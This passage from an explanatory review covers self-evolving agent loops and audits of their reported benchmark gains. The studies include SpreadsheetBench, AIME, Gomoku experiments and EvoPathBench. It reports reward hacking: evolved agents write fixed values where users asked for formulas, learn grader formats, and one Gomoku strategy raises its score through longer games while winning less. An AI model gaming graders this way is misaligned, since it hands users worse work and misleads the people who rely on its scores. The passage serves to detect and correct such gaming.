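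The same method works for code. On ALFWorld, two harness-evolving methods gained 16 to 32 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Luna. The original agent remembered only the last two steps of its history, and one run gained 29 points by changing only that limit. The improvement was real, but an engineer could have made it by editing one setting.

### Repairing the test

Once the reviewer knows which instruction produces the gain, they can check whether the test was right to reward it. Zeng and colleagues found shortcuts in eight of the twelve benchmarks and repaired them by recalculating the spreadsheets, dropping the questions with the telltale option, and replacing exact text matching with grading by meaning. When they rescored the same evolved prompts and skills, the median gain over 22 model-benchmark pairs fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

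| Benchmark and model | Reported gain | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, Luna | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
| AIME 2025, Luna | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench, Luna | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA, Luna | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA, GPT-5.4 nano | +21.0 | +18.9 | −0.2 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | +13.6 | +9.7 | +7.6 |

HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, is the clearest exception. GEPA's prompts helped the models find more of the relevant articles, and gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair.

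The original version's score on the repaired test can be enough to cast doubt on a reported gain. GPT-5.4 nano's reported gain on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 55.3 points. After the repair, the unevolved model scored 85.8%, so it could have improved by at most 14.2 points. Most of the reported gain therefore couldn't have come from better mathematical ability.

These results also cast doubt on SkillOpt's reported rise from 41.8 to 80.7 on SpreadsheetBench, which is similar in size to SkillOpt-Lite's published gains of 36 to 45 points there. Zeng and colleagues didn't audit SkillOpt's own result, so they haven't shown that the same flaw produced it, but the figure is worth rechecking with a grader that recalculates formulas.

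A repaired grader can still measure the wrong ability. SearchQA is meant to test whether a model can answer from search results. When Zeng and colleagues removed the search results, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell only from 84.2 to 81.9, and the other two models did slightly better. Removing the information a task supposedly requires is an easy extra check.

Repairs to the grading can introduce new errors. When answers were graded by meaning, one that didn't match the reference exactly passed only if two language models both accepted it. The reviewer should read a sample of the changed verdicts before trusting a new score.

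### When fitting the format is a real gain

A team might reply that following a required format is part of the job. If another program reads the answer and accepts only a bare integer, an agent that adds units will fail in practice as well as in the test. Learning to omit the units is then useful, and grading by meaning would hide that improvement.

Learning the grader's format is useful when users need that same format, but the resulting gain supports a claim about formatting, not reasoning. On AIME, the original Luna scored 11.5% under the released grader and 80.3% under the repaired one, so it could already solve most of the problems. Before measuring the gain, the team should give the original agent the same formatting instruction as the evolved agent. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury documents, the official instructions already asked for a bare value. The version released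 with SkillOpt-Lite left that instruction out, so evolution was partly restoring it.

The reply fails on SpreadsheetBench, where the instructions for 151 of the 281 test tasks ask for a formula. A user who asks for a formula probably wants the cell to update when the data changes, so an agent that writes a fixed number has adapted to the grader at the user's expense. A reviewer can decide such cases by asking whether the user would want the behaviour if the grader didn't exist.

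### Running the loop again on the repaired test

A loop that exploited a broken test might have found real improvements with a sound one. Zeng and colleagues therefore reran the methods with the repaired tests throughout. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, methods that evolve prompts and skills gained at most 1.9 points, except for one gain of 5.8 points that came partly from avoiding functions the recalculation software couldn't handle. On HotpotQA, GEPA again improved all three models, by 3.5 to 8.9 points.

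The new runs also show that loops learned a shortcut more often when it added more points. Writing values instead of formulas added about 30 points under the original spreadsheet grader, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found it. Under the repaired grader, it added about 6 points, or two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and only 2 of 12 newly evolved skills kept the behaviour.

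Even after the repair, the grader compared values, so it accepted a number where the user had asked for a formula. One method that evolves the agent's code gained 11 to 13 points on the spreadsheet tasks that ask for a formula, and only 3 to 4 on the others. After a rerun, the reviewer should check again where the new gains are.

### From stored lessons to better play

Even with a sound test, one final score can hide what the changes do. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, studied this in Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to place five stones in a row wins. They use "artifact" for anything a loop stores for later use, such as a note, a skill or code. They define five properties:

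1. *Artifact formation*: the loop has stored something that takes part in later decisions.
2. *Behavioural activation*: the artifact changes what the agent does in the same situation by more than chance.
3. *Task-relation realisation*: the changed actions serve the task better overall.
4. *Boundary-safe reuse*: no other part of the system undoes an advantage the agent already has.
5. *Capability extension*: later versions add new benefits and keep the old ones.

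By this definition, a capability has formed when the third and fourth properties both hold. The researchers tested the third on 1,876 fixed positions for which a program listed the good moves. They tested the fourth by checking whether the agent took every available one-move win in 20 full games, and the fifth by comparing successive versions position by position.

Three systems evolved with the same language model, and each failed at a different point. Reflexion, which stores written lessons, appeared to choose good moves more often. The rate of good moves is the share of moves that are legal times the share of legal moves that are good. On the main set of 1,756 positions, one set of lessons changed this from

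49.8% × 16.0% ≈ 8.0% to 83.5% × 12.3% ≈ 10.3%

With the lessons, the agent broke the rules less often, but its legal moves got worse. This could have happened because the newly legal moves came in harder positions. Ban and colleagues therefore compared only positions where the agent moved legally both with and without the lessons. Even there, the lessons turned good moves into bad ones more often than bad moves into good ones.

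Voyager, which stores skills as code, learned to build rows of four stones with both ends open. It built such rows in all 20 games but lost every game. Each time, it could have won immediately, but the script that chose between skills checked for threats first and blocked the opponent instead. Removing one attacking skill, which had led to these double threats, changed the result from 20 losses to 20 wins. The code fully explains this failure, but the 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are weak evidence about Voyager in general.

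The third system was a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that rewrites its playing strategy. The table shows its main line of versions. The loop's score combined results against three opponents, and the wins in the table are against the strongest of them.

| Version | Loop's score | Good moves on fixed positions | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 48.7% | 20 |
| OB-1 | 150.4 | 78.6% | 0 |
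| OB-2 | 275.2 | 70.7% | 15 |
| OB-3 | 347.0 | 70.5% | 19 |
| OB-5 | 357.8 | 64.6% | 9 |
| OB-6 | 312.6 | 63.0% | 0 |

From OB-3 to OB-5, the score rose while wins fell from 19 to 9. The score was 150 times the win rate against this opponent, plus the average number of moves per game. At the win rates in the table, ten fewer wins would lower the score by 75 points, but longer games added more than that. OB-5's other 11 games reached the 200-move limit without a result.

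Ban and colleagues conclude that OB-3 had formed a capability and that later versions eroded it. Whether OB-3 had formed one is debatable. It chose good moves more often than the original program and took all 19 of its chances to win in one move, but the original had won all 20 games and was the better choice for anyone who needed to beat this opponent. OB-1 had the best result on the fixed positions and lost every game, so that test is an imperfect proxy too.

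### Testing every frozen version on new tasks

A reviewer with access to the promoted versions can freeze each one, so that it learns nothing during testing, and run them all on the same new tasks. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed OB-3's 19 wins and the decline after it.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark in which agents trade in simulated markets and have five opportunities to update their memories or skills. The benchmark saves a read-only copy of the agent before the first update and after each of the five, then tests each copy on episodes that the agent never learns from.

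Each frozen version is compared with an agent that went through the same episodes but stored nothing, which gives the total gain. It is also tested with its stored memories or skills switched off, which shows whether its performance depends on them. The results below use the benchmark's own score scale.

| Method | Gain on similar new episodes | Gain under changed conditions | Effect of the stored skills |
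|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | +1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |

SkillBoost's gain shrank under changed conditions but remained positive, and it depended on the stored skills. SkillOpt improved on similar episodes but got worse under changed conditions, and switching off its skills made almost no difference overall. A reviewer who looked only at the first column would have ranked SkillOpt and Trace2Skill about equal.

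EvoPathBench also tests whether agents keep what they have learned. After two lessons on one kind of market, the agent gets three on others and then returns to the first. SkillOpt lost 0.53 more on average than the agent that stored nothing, and 5.20 more in the worst tenth of cases. The other methods lost less than that agent. When the market's rules changed partway through, no method adapted reliably.

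The loops also generated candidate updates that would have brought substantial gains on new episodes, but they selected updates that did worse. An earlier or rejected version may therefore be better than the final one. The reviewer could recommend that version instead after measuring it on another set of unused tasks.
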